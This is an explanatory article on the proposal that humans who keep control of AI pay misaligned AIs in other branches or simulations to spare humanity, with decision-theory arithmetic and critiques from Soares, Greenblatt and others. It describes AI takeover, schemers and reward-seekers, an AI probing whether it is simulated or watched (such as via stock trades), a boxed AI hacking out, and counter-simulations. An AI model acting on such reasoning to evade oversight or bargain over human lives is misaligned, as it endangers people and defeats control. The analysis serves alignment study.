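# Paying misaligned AIs in other worlds to spare humanity

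## The idea and the concepts it relies on

Some writers on AI risk have proposed that if humans build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and keep control of it, they should spend a small part of their resources rewarding certain misaligned AIs. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The rewards would go to misaligned AIs that took over their own worlds, or simulated ones, and let the humans there live. A misaligned AI that expects such rewards might find it worthwhile to spare people it would otherwise have killed.

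A successful world is one where humans keep control of advanced AI, and a failed world is one where a misaligned AI takes over. In the simplest case, an AI that wants only paperclips takes over a failed world and leaves the humans there one planet, Earth. Humans in a successful world give ten planets over to paperclips because they predict that the AI in the failed world would leave its humans alone. The AI gives up one planet in the failed world and gains ten in the successful one. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) uses these figures for a version in which the successful humans run simulations and reward the AIs inside them.

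### Indifference rather than hatred

The paperclip maximizer is the field's stock example of a misaligned AI. Its only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, and being intelligent need not give it a more sensible one. It has a reason to get rid of people even though it doesn't dislike them, because they live on a planet whose matter and energy it could use, and they might build a second AI to compete with it. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, imagines such an AI turning its makers into paperclips and explains why: "Because you get more paperclips that way." Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that misaligned AI would by default kill everyone.

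A deal is possible with an AI that is indifferent to humans, because it needs compensation only for giving up their planet. An AI that hated humans would also want something for letting them live. Soares agrees that a paperclip maximizer will cooperate with anyone when cooperating gets it more paperclips, but he objects to people who expect it to be generous.

### Branches and measure

The other worlds in the proposal are usually branches, as described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation, when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, and the world splits into two branches, each with its own copy of everyone. Small quantum differences grow into large ones over the years, such as different weather or different children being conceived, so humans might lose control of AI in some branches and keep it in others.

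Each branch has a measure, which is its weight when outcomes are added up across all branches. Physicists calculate it by squaring a quantity called the amplitude. A quantum coin with a 90 percent chance of heads produces a heads branch with nine times the measure of the tails branch. An AI that cares about paperclips in every branch will therefore multiply the number of planets it gets in each branch by that branch's measure. Giving up one planet in failed worlds for ten in successful worlds benefits the AI if ten times the measure of the successful worlds exceeds the measure of the failed ones, so successful worlds must make up more than one eleventh of the total. If they make up only 1 percent, the humans have to offer more than 99 planets for one.

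A reader who rejects many worlds can replace branches with possible worlds and measure with probability. Before anyone knows the outcome, there is some chance that humans keep control and some chance that they don't, and the arithmetic is the same. On this reading, however, the other world may not exist, so for the deal to work, an AI that has already won must care about what would have happened had it lost.

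A person's uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed also doesn't tell them the measure of branches in which it does. Suppose someone gives humanity a 50 percent chance because nobody yet knows how hard it is to make an AI safe. The difficulty may be much the same in every nearby branch, in which case nearly all of them succeed or nearly all of them fail. Soares stresses this distinction in the comments under Matolcsi's post, and it directly affects how much the successful branches have available to spend.

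### Trade without contact

Nothing passes between branches after they divide, so the AI and the humans can't negotiate, sign a contract or send goods. They could still engage in acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The humans predict which kinds of AI would have spared people in return for payment, and pay those. The AI predicts whether humans in other branches would pay, and if so, spares the humans in its own. For the trade to work, each side must also care about what happens in the other's branch.

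The proposal works only if the payment depends on the AI's behaviour. Soares illustrates this with a predictor who puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, whatever the chooser is going to do. The chooser should then take both boxes. Leaving the second box makes sense only if the predictor fills the first one for people it expects to leave the second. With these sums, the predictor then needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05 percent of the time. Similarly, humans who made paperclips for every AI regardless of its behaviour would give an AI no reason to spare humanity, since it could collect the paperclips and use up the Earth as well.

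### Two theories of rational choice

Whether the AI should act on such a prediction depends on what it considers a rational choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they differ in cases where somebody has predicted that choice.

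One such case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller without cash is dying in the desert. A selfish driver offers a lift to town for $10,000, payable from a cash machine on arrival, but only if the driver judges that the traveller will pay. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1 million and the driver judges correctly 90 percent of the time. A traveller with a policy of paying gets the lift 90 percent of the time and gains $990,000 when that happens, for an expected value of $891,000. A traveller with a policy of not paying gets the lift only when the driver is wrong, for an expected value of $100,000. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.3 percent of the time.

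By the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, however, the ride is over. Paying the driver would now only lose the traveller money, so a traveller who follows CDT doesn't pay, and a perceptive driver predicts this and drives off without them. A traveller who follows UDT pays. In the desert, the CDT follower would gladly have signed a binding contract to pay, if that had been possible.

The hitchhiker pays after getting a ride, but in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, the person who pays gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. Under CDT you refuse, because paying won't get you any money. Under UDT you compare policies as if the coin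 had not yet been tossed. Paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing, so you pay the $100 even though you will never benefit from it in the world where the coin landed tails.

Both sides of the deal with misaligned AIs have this form. The AI that has won gives up a planet for a reward in worlds where it lost, and the humans who have won, though already safe, give up ten planets to help people in worlds where humans lost. If the coin is quantum, the other outcome is a real branch with real people or paperclips in it. I think that makes giving up planets much less strange than if the other outcome had never happened.

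Not everyone accepts the updateless answer. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting under Matolcsi's post, cares intrinsically only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as an earlier self would have wanted. On this view, the traveller at the cash machine is better off not paying, and the traveller in the desert had different incentives. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, finds it puzzling that an earlier self would ever want to overrule a later self who knows more about which world is real. Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, rating it only as better than any other specific approach now available, so it would be rash to assume that a misaligned AI must follow it. An AI that follows CDT might still respond to a reward that could reach it causally, which is one reason the proposal involves simulations.

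### Why both sides can gain

Trade requires the parties to value things differently, and here they differ in how much they value having more of the same thing. A paperclip maximizer has linear returns, meaning each extra planet is worth as much to it as the last. Many humans have steeply diminishing returns. They would give almost anything for the first planet, where their families live, and would hardly notice losing the billionth.

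Suppose that a successful world and a failed world have equal measure and a billion reachable planets each.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed world | AI 1,000,000,000; humans 0 | AI 999,999,999; humans 1 |
| Successful world | AI 0; humans 1,000,000,000 | AI 10; humans 999,999,990 |

The AI cares only about its total number of planets across the two worlds, which rises by nine. The humans' total falls by nine. But suppose they value having *n* planets in a world at *n*/(*n* + 1), a formula chosen only because it flattens out quickly. Then keeping one planet in the failed world raises value there from 0 to 0.5, while giving up ten planets in the successful world lowers value there by about 0.00000000000000001. With numbers like these, humans could give the AI far more than ten planets and still gain overall.

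Humans whose returns are also linear gain nothing from the trade. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, may value each additional planet as much as the last, and Matolcsi concedes that the trade is bad for such a person. The trade appeals to people with the more ordinary wish that their friends and their friends' children not be killed.

### How the idea developed

The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is one that Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined a rogue AI that is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places. He proposed that people promise that, if a friendly AI arrives instead, they will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that cannot tell it is a copy. They would shut the copy down if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish the calculation if it reformed. The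 real rogue AI, having read the promise on the internet, couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

Nelson developed the scheme further in the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and the entries before it. In one puzzle there, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would build a misaligned AI by mistake, but nobody knows which. A coin toss decides who builds the only AI, and its two outcomes play the role of branches. Suppose Alice is the competent one. She announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will run Bob's misaligned AI in a simulation and shut it off unless it treats people well. For the misaligned AI, seizing everything has a payoff of 1 if its world is real and 0 if it is simulated, while treating people well has a payoff of 0.999 either way. Treating people well is therefore the better choice if the AI assigns a probability above 0.001 to being in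 the simulation.

Nelson's promise would use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's later resources, and would be worth making if it cut the chance of destruction from 50 percent to just under 49.9995 percent. Nelson listed ways it could fail, such as the AI destroying the world before it thought about simulations, and admitted that no human would accept the argument if it were aimed at them. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga had considered a similar argument aimed at a human, Dr. Evil, and concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred.

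Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the idea anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes it as an AI behaving in ways that simulators would reward because it thinks it might be in a simulation. Bostrom expected it to work best on AIs with modest goals. An AI that always wants more paperclips would reason that it can make far more of them if its world is real, and might therefore act as though its world is real. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, retells a version by Stuart Armstrong with the roles reversed, in which an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message, and will torture them unless he lets it out.

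*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) brought acausal trade into the idea. It proposes building an AI that wants, besides its main goal, some trivial object to exist in distant parts of the universe. Alien AIs could make the object using few resources, in return for influence over what the AI does at home. If a few of the aliens cared about humans, a little of that influence would go to helping humans. Bostrom calculates that a paperclip maximizer with 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies would trade away 10<sup>9</sup> of them to get one percent more of the alien AIs to cooperate, and that a thousand galaxies would be left for humans even after some harsh discounts. By the paper's formula, the maximizer would trade away closer to 10<sup>8</sup> galaxies, which leaves a hundred for humans, still far more than one planet. Bostrom thought that without the added goal,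 a paperclip maximizer might not find acausal trade worthwhile at all, perhaps because it valued only the paperclips it caused itself.

Soares's 2022 essay argues against the hope that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Most of it deals with people who try to bargain with an AI they built. When a commenter asked about neighbouring branches where humanity succeeds, Soares, by Matolcsi's account, conceded that a trade with those branches might work, but doubted that the survivors there would have the resources for it, know whom to pay, or want to pay. Matolcsi found no post that set out the strongest form of the argument and published one on LessWrong on 29 September 2024, partly so that a future AI might read it as evidence that some humans would pay. Nelson had threatened to shut down an AI that refused, but Matolcsi rejects threats and would let such an AI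 keep running, with nothing beyond a server to run on.

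## The offer, step by step

The scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* begins with humans building a superintelligence that does what they want. They then spread through space until they meet advanced aliens or reach the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which the expansion of the universe makes everything unreachable. After that, they use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI.

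In some of the simulations, the AI is misaligned and takes over. At that point it is clever enough to defeat its makers but hasn't yet built much more intelligent successors, so the simulation only has to fool an AI at that level. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the humans could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it built AI, and surround each planet with a shell of fake stars to hide what was happening outside. Matolcsi doubts this would be necessary.

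The humans watch what the AI does once it is in charge. If they approve, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. If they disapprove, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

The offer is meant to influence AIs that nobody is simulating. An AI that takes over a real failed world can't tell its situation from the simulated ones, so it may decide that giving up one planet is worth a good chance of getting ten. Nobody in its world will ever reward it. If it spares the humans there, it does so because it had to decide before it knew whether its world was real.

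### The approved behaviour

To earn its planets, the AI has to do three things in this order:

1. It stabilizes the world and makes sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people.
2. It changes its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may step in only as far as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.
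3. Only then does it make itself much smarter or better informed, to the level where it could expect to find out whether it is in a simulation.

After that, it can go off and conquer the rest of the universe.

The second step may be hard. To bind itself and its successors, the AI must make a goal survive every later change to its code, which is close to the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would give it as much time as it needs, and thinks this would add little extra work, since a sensible AI would solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself. The humans reward the AI only after their own superintelligence has checked that the commitment will hold.

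The AI also breaks the rules if it starts testing whether its world is real before binding itself. It might do this by building successors that could detect a simulation, by colonizing so much space that the simulators would have to simulate a far larger world, or by running calculations that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. The humans would stop an AI that did any of these things too early, even if it hadn't hurt anyone.

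The order matters because an AI that has to bind itself while still in doubt can't treat a simulation and a real failed world differently. If the humans also paid AIs that ran their tests first, an AI could leave people alone until it found out where it was. It would then bind itself and collect ten planets if it was in a simulation, but use up the Earth if it was in a real failed world, where nobody was watching. It would get the full reward without giving up anything, and the humans would have spent their planets encouraging AIs to kill everyone in the worlds they wanted to protect.

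The commitment must also be permanent. As an AI in a real failed world spreads through space, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, since simulators would be unlikely to simulate so many galaxies. By then, the rule against harming humans will already be part of its code.

A commenter called gb argued that the rule about timing would also keep the AI from dismissing humans as too incompetent ever to have built a safe superintelligence. The AI would need evidence about people to conclude this, and it must bind itself before gathering that evidence. This seems doubtful, because an AI able to take over the world would already know a great deal about people.

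### What the AI earns

Matolcsi lists what different kinds of treatment would be worth:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 10 planets |
| Kills some people while taking over, then leaves the others alone | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to the number killed |
| Permanently leaves at least some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically, but saves their minds as software and runs them in a virtual world | At most 2 planets |
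| Leaves people alone and makes improvements they welcome | 20 planets |

An AI that killed 30 percent of humanity would therefore get seven planets. Because the minimum is two planets, an AI that has killed nearly everyone still has a reason to spare the survivors.

The humans would pay for software copies only if their superintelligence confirmed that the copies have experiences like those of the original people. Matolcsi deliberately sets this payment low because the offer is based on the ordinary wish for people to go on living physically.

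The AI earns the extra ten planets only for improvements that the payers approve of and that the people on Earth don't really object to. It might, for example, end animal suffering in a way that hardly bothers humans, or run a pleasant simulated afterlife for people who agree to it. It should be cautious about making such changes, because Matolcsi would largely defer to what people in 2024 would have approved of.

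The deductions would do little to restrain an AI in the middle of a takeover. If it is racing against humans or other AIs, weapons of mass destruction might improve its chances of winning a whole universe, which is worth far more than a few planets. Matolcsi expects that such an AI wouldn't bother to bomb Papua New Guinea, but might well bomb the United States.

Some AIs would want things that the humans couldn't decently give them. The humans would then look for a substitute that the AI considers just as good. For example, if an AI loved hunting foxes, they might offer it thirty planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing.

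Other AIs would have little use for planets, because they care only about their own survival or about finishing some limited task. Matolcsi offers these AIs survival instead, and asks much more of them. The AI should build a successor that shares human values, apart from a built-in duty to protect the old AI, and then hand over power to it. In a simulation, an AI that does this is certain to survive. One that only spares people has a 50 percent chance of surviving, and one that harms them unnecessarily has at most a 25 percent chance.

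These terms could encourage AIs to take over just to collect the reward for handing power back. So Matolcsi adds that an AI that could have schemed, but let its makers train it to share their values, should get at least as much. The humans would save a copy of the AI before training changed its goals, and revive that copy later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if an AI were this easy to win over, others would make it offers too, raising the amount needed to persuade it. Matolcsi agreed that this more ambitious bargain probably wouldn't work.

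### Why an AI that refuses still gets a server

Matolcsi's main reason for treating uncooperative AIs decently is moral, because a simulated AI might be conscious. The humans can't avoid this problem by simulating only AIs that aren't conscious, because a conscious AI would then know that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore proposes that anyone who creates such beings must make sure they all end up glad to exist. The same goes for the simulated humans. Ideally they would have no experiences or be played by actors from outside. Failing that, they should get an afterlife good enough to make up for anything they suffered.

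This rule could leave humanity unprotected if humans accidentally build an AI that can never be glad to exist. The AI could reason that no decent simulator would have created it, conclude that its world is real, and kill everyone. Matolcsi considers such an AI unlikely and would keep the rule anyway.

The humans also have a strategic reason not to punish AIs that refuse, because punishment would turn their offer into a threat, meaning a commitment to make the AI worse off, at some loss to themselves, in order to change what it does. Giving in to threats invites more of them, so a sophisticated AI might ignore them all as a policy. Soares made this argument in a 2022 essay against people who hope to control an AI by running many copies of it and making the disobedient ones miserable.

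An AI that ignores threats can still accept payment. The offer leaves a paperclip maximizer no worse off if it refuses, because it loses no paperclips when humans simulate a copy of it and that copy ends up on a server. But Soares points out in the comments that an AI that cares about the average experience of all its copies would have been better off if nobody had created the ones that end up on servers, so it could reasonably see the whole scheme as a threat.

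### The same deal without simulations

Matolcsi regards the scheme as basically a form of acausal trade. Greenblatt argues that if an AI has linear returns and follows something like UDT, the humans don't need to simulate it, as long as they can predict its actions accurately enough.

In this version, the humans predict which kinds of misaligned AI would have spared people in other worlds, then fill some planets with whatever those AIs value. The AIs themselves don't have to be there.

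The humans could avoid the moral problem of creating conscious AIs and simulated populations by predicting what an AI would do instead of simulating it. Matolcsi accepted this version for AIs that follow UDT, but wasn't sure that anyone could predict such a complicated mind without in effect simulating it. In any case, Matolcsi expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the planets.

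An AI that follows UDT would go on sparing people even after learning that its world is real, so it also has less need for the rule about binding itself early.

The AI also has to predict what humans in other branches would do, and Greenblatt thinks this could be a problem early on. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at such predictions. If its early decisions don't depend on what those humans do, they have no reason to pay for them. Greenblatt suggests that the humans would at least need to make a clear and binding promise in advance, so that the AI had less to work out.

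### How much the humans have to offer

Whether the humans simulate the AI or only predict it, the same condition tells us if the offer is good enough. Let *c* be the sparing cost, meaning the fraction of its reachable resources that the AI gives up by leaving humans alive. Let *f* be the fraction of their resources that humans in successful worlds offer in return, and let *w* be the measure of successful worlds divided by the measure of failed ones. An AI with linear returns that cares equally about all branches does better by sparing people if

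*w* × *f* > *c*

To derive this, suppose that the failed worlds have a measure of 1, so the successful ones have a measure of *w*, and that every world contains one unit of resources. An AI that takes everything in the failed worlds and gets nothing in the successful ones has a total of 1. An AI that spares people keeps 1 − *c* in the failed worlds and receives *f* in the successful ones, for a total of 1 − *c* + *w* × *f*. This is greater than 1 whenever *w* × *f* is greater than *c*.

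The simulations give the same result. Suppose each world has *N* planets, and successful humans run *n* simulations and give the AI *k* planets for each. If the AI's policy is to spare people, it loses one planet in each failed world, so *c* is 1/*N*. It gains *n* × *k* planets in each successful world, so *f* is *n* × *k*/*N*. It loses nothing by sparing the simulated Earths, because it could never have made real paperclips from them.

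Only the product of *n* and *k* matters here. A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth the same to this AI as a single prediction with a reward of ten million. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but would still run the million simulations in case the AI that takes over reasons differently.

Soares reaches nearly the same condition in the comments. If humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worthwhile to the AI as long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than preserving the humans would take. Here 1/*Y* is *f*, and when success is rare, 1/*X* is almost the same as *w*.

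Leaving humans on Earth might delay the AI's expansion into space by a year, and Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of its resources as a result. Matolcsi also thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in 10 million of humanity's resources. Suppose, for example, that humans keep control of AI in 20 percent of worlds by measure.

- The sparing cost *c* is 0.00000001.
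- The offer *f* is 0.0000001.
- The ratio *w* is 20/80, or 0.25.
- The product *w* × *f* is 0.000000025, which is two and a half times *c*.

The AI should therefore spare the humans. If humans keep control in only 5 percent of worlds, *w* falls to about 0.053 and *w* × *f* to about 0.000000005, half of what the AI would give up. The successful humans would then have to offer more than *c*/*w*, or about one part in 5 million of everything they own, to persuade the AI.

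Ten planets would be far too little to compensate the AI for this loss, since one part in 100 million of the reachable universe includes whole galaxies. Matolcsi acknowledges that ten is a made-up number. The successful humans would set the actual compensation later, once they could see how much the AI expected to lose and estimate how likely humanity had been to succeed.

The calculation assumes that the humans always judge the AI correctly. Suppose instead that they are right with probability *q*, whatever the AI does. An AI that spares people then gets paid with probability *q*, and one that kills them gets paid by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Sparing people raises the chance of payment by 2*q* − 1, so the condition becomes

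*w* × *f* × (2*q* − 1) > *c*

If the humans are right 90 percent of the time, the offer loses only a fifth of its value. If they are right half the time, no payment could be large enough, because the AI is just as likely to get it whether or not it spares humanity. Doubts about whether the humans would pay have a milder effect. An AI that thinks there is an even chance they would pay should count half of *f*.

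An AI with diminishing returns in each world would usually settle for less. It would hardly miss a planet in a failed world, where it already has almost everything, but its first few planets in a successful world, where it otherwise has nothing, would be worth a lot to it.

### The offers that Soares refuted

Soares's 2022 essay discusses several similar offers. In one, humans want the AI to leave them half the universe, so the sparing cost is 0.5. If successful and failed worlds have equal measure, the successful humans would have to give away more than half of their own universe to get half of another. If successful worlds have less than half the measure of failed ones, even giving away everything wouldn't be enough.

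The person in the essay who hopes for half the universe has the AI locked in a box and offers to let it out in exchange. Soares replies that the AI would hack its way out, and that the bargain would fail even if it couldn't, because the person can't understand the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. An AI that plans to cheat therefore gets out as easily as an honest one and ends up with twice as much. Anyone who could understand an AI that thoroughly could probably build a safe one instead.

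Another plan is to reward the AI with part of what it hands over. The AI gives humans half the universe, and they use some of it to run simulations in which they reward copies of the AI for its generosity. If these rewards come to 1 percent of the universe, as Soares supposes, the AI would end up with 51 percent if it agreed and 100 percent if it refused. More simulations wouldn't help, because the humans can never give back more than they received. Matolcsi's offer avoids this problem because the planets come from worlds where the AI would otherwise have had nothing.

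A third plan is for people today to train the AI in more and more complicated simulated worlds, so that it could never be sure it had reached the real one. Soares expects the AI to notice the difference easily. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and it is the first where the AI could find a convincing explanation of how it came to exist. The AI could also make brilliant stock trades and check whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were trading. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool a superintelligence. But a civilization with many galaxies and its own superintelligence would have a much better chance of fooling a young AI, especially as it could step in before the AI finished its tests.

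Some of Soares's other arguments apply at least partly to Matolcsi's offer. Payment must still depend on what the AI really does, though humans who can watch the AI in a simulation can meet this requirement much more easily than someone guessing what an AI in a box will do. Soares also argues that humans couldn't explain what they wanted precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi answers that the offer asks only for people to be left alone, not for an ideal future, and that an AI has had plenty of practice in training at predicting what humans will reward. This answers most of the objection, but the AI could still misjudge what the payers mean by living freely, or how much interference they would consider necessary.

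Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi finds this argument the closest to a real objection, but replies that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth just before a takeover would think first of a civilization descended from people like us, which would have an obvious reason to reward kindness. That makes the offer more credible, but it doesn't rule out better offers from somebody else.

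Greenblatt thinks the essay is right that decision theory won't persuade an AI to give humans a large share of the universe, but wrong to suggest that it can't get them a very small one. Soares at first rejected Matolcsi's offer too, then added a correction after Greenblatt pointed out that it requires only one planet, which "makes the deal worthwhile". Soares still doubts that the survivors would have enough resources for it, and expects others to offer the AI more.

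## Which AIs would accept, and what simulations add

The condition *w* × *f* > *c* applies to an AI that values every extra planet as much as the last and cares about all branches. Nobody knows whether the first AI able to take over a world would have such values. AIs with other goals would want other kinds of payment, and some might not accept any.

### What each kind of AI gains

A paperclip maximizer that cares about all branches gains paperclips from the deal, so it has no reason to turn it down, even though the gain is tiny. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt supposes that it gives up one part in 100 million of its own universe and receives one part in a million of another universe of equal measure, which leaves it with 1.00000099 universes instead of 1.

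A maximizer that cares only about paperclips in its own universe is harder to pay, because a reward in another branch is worth nothing to it. But if it is in a simulation, the simulators live in the same universe as the computer it runs on, so they can pay it there. Suppose they offer ten planets for one, and the AI assigns probability *q* to being in a simulation. By sparing people it gains 10*q* planets on average and loses 1 − *q*, so it should accept if *q* is more than one eleventh. An AI that follows CDT makes the same calculation, because it counts only what its choice causes, and sparing people causes someone to pay in a simulation but not in a real failed world.

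Other AIs might care about the average experience of all their copies rather than what the universe contains. Soares thinks such an AI could see the offer as a threat. Suppose that ruling a universe is worth 1 to it, ten planets are worth 0.5 and a server is worth 0.1, and that humans run 1,000 simulations for every real AI. The average copy gets about 0.5 if every copy spares people and about 0.1 if every copy refuses, but it would have gotten 1 if humans had run no simulations. If humans could predict that the AI would always refuse, they would have no reason to simulate it, so Soares expects a sane AI of this kind to ignore the offer.

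This argument depends on the AI caring about the average of its experiences. If it cares about the sum instead, a thousand copies on servers add 100 to the 1 it would have had anyway, so they leave it better off. Greenblatt agrees that simulating an AI that cares about its copies' experiences could amount to a threat. But he thinks humans could probably make a deal with AIs that are happy to have simulated copies as long as they get something like a millionth of the universe.

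Matolcsi would reward an AI that only wants to survive, or to finish a limited task, with better odds of survival in the simulation. To see how such an AI might respond, suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance it is in a simulation, and that in a real failed world it is certain to survive if it kills everyone, slightly less likely to survive if it leaves people alone, and a little less likely again if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. The figures for the real world are invented, and those for the simulation are Matolcsi's.

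| What the AI does | Survival if its world is real | Survival if simulated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms people unnecessarily | 100% | 25% | 92.5% |
| Leaves people alone | 99.9% | 50% | 94.9% |
| Hands over power | 99% | 100% | 99.1% |

With these figures, an AI that cares only about survival does better by leaving people alone than by harming them if it puts the chance that it is in a simulation above about 0.4 percent. Above about 1.8 percent, it does better still by handing over power.

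Matolcsi noticed that this AI could instead keep its power, run many simulations of its own early life, and let all the copies survive. Most copies of its young self would then be in its own simulations, where they would have nothing to fear. The commenter avturchin objected that millions of copies would take more resources than preserving a few planets of humans, but this hardly matters to an AI that has a whole universe and no other use for it. Matolcsi didn't know whether the AI would prefer this plan to handing over power. Leaving people alone would still take few resources and improve its chances in case humans were running the simulation.

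### Reward-seekers

Developers train AIs by scoring what the AIs do, so an AI may come to want the score itself. In July 2026, on its alignment blog, OpenAI defined a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

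*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seekers as one kind of fitness-seeker. Fitness-seekers want to influence what AIs do once deployed, or want something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want the influence as a means to something else, so a paperclip maximizer that behaved well in training in order to take over later would be a schemer. An AI could also have a jumble of motives that happen to produce the same behaviour, and it would be hard for anyone in another branch to work out what to pay it.

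A reward-seeker looks like the AI that would accept the least in return for sparing humanity. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for what it is doing now, and many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with modest or trivial resources. Simulators could give it a perfect score and keep their ten planets.

However, an AI that has taken over the world can give itself a perfect score. It would care what simulators wanted only if it suspected that the scoring system it had seized was part of a simulation. Matolcsi's simulators reward the AI only after it has stabilized the world and bound itself never to harm people, which could take years. The reward might also come too late to interest an AI that cares about the score for its current task.

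### Goals that the payers can't serve

Matolcsi thinks an AI trained on human data could plausibly have strong wishes about what happens to people or other conscious beings. Some of these wishes would be odd but tolerable, such as filling space with rats on heroin. With others, giving the AI ten planets would be an atrocity. The AI might also want to do something to the particular people in its world. The simulators couldn't let it take away those people's freedom, and if the people turned out to be actors, the AI might lose interest in them.

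In such cases, Matolcsi would look for an acceptable substitute, as with the robot foxes. The humans might offer much more than usual if the AI gave up its worst plans, which it would otherwise carry out across a whole universe. Even a total utilitarian could want this deal, despite gaining nothing from the ordinary one.

Whether a substitute exists depends on how directly the two sides' wishes conflict. The commenter TsviBT imagines an AI that tortures simulated people to get information. If it could get nearly the same information without causing suffering, it might agree to switch methods in exchange for a planet, but no such trade is possible if it wants the suffering itself. Matolcsi admits that some AIs might accept no decent compromise, and that such an AI would probably destroy the Earth even if it believed it was in a simulation.

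### Does the number of simulations matter?

Matolcsi proposes running so many simulations that the AI will think it is much more likely to be in one than not. Soares argues that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the outside world. He says this holds even if humans keep control of AI in only one branch out of a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there, so that simulated copies outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1.

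According to Soares, a paperclip maximizer should ignore this ratio and choose whichever policy turns more of reality into paperclips. If the humans gave it everything they had, it would gain a billionth of a universe. Matolcsi estimates that it might lose one part in 100 million by sparing people, which is ten times as much. So the AI should refuse if it would lose that much, even though nearly all of its copies are in simulations.

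The AI gets the same answer if it reasons about whether it is probably in a simulation. A trillion simulated copies have to share one universe, so each can receive at most a trillionth of it. The odds that the AI is simulated are 1,000 to 1, and multiplying the trillionth by 1,000 gives a billionth, which is again a tenth of what the AI would lose if its world were real. Running more simulations would divide the same universe into smaller payments. Extra simulations help only if the humans also increase the total payment, which they could do without simulating anyone.

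Oliver Habryka, another commenter, called the plan to simulate the AI millions of times "mostly a distraction" and would have kept only the trade between branches. Matolcsi would run the simulations in case the AI isn't an ideal reasoner, and finds the critics strangely confident that it will be one. The AI might instead follow something like causal decision theory (CDT), which Matolcsi considers very common among humans. Habryka disagrees that it is common, pointing to how people naturally respond to threats.

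If the AI does follow CDT, humans must actually run the simulations. Suppose they run *n* simulations in each successful world. The weight of simulated copies relative to real ones is then *n* × *w* to 1, and an AI offered ten planets for one should accept if 10 × *n* × *w* is greater than 1. An AI that follows UDT would accept a total payment of 10 × *n* planets on the same condition, but it would also respond to a payment based on a prediction. With no simulations, *n* is zero, and the CDT follower has no chance of causing anyone to pay it.

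The number of simulations also matters if the AI acts only on whatever it thinks is most likely. Suppose *w* is 0.25, and humans run one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. The AI would put the chance that it is in the simulation at 20 percent, conclude that its world is real, and kill everyone. If humans instead split the same reward across a million simulations, at ten planets each, the AI would put the chance at 99.9996 percent.

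Soares objects that a plan requiring an AI to be irrational in one precise way is no better than hoping for a safe AI, because people have about as little ability to produce one as the other. This is less serious for the offer as a whole, because a large enough payment gives an ideal reasoner enough reason to accept, and the simulations might persuade some other AIs as well. The objection is a bigger problem for Matolcsi's hope that an AI would hand back power, because only certain kinds of AI would do so.

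Habryka also warned that anyone who fools young superintelligences should expect retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that the simulations aren't meant to trick an AI into acting against its own interests, since the offer should leave it better off.

### Counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq objected under Matolcsi's post that if humans can run simulations to influence a young AI, an AI that has already won can do the same. Suppose humans win with a small probability *p* and then run *s* simulations. The AI wins with probability 1 − *p* and then runs *t* simulations of its younger self, in which the young AI gets to pursue its goals and nobody rewards it for sparing people.

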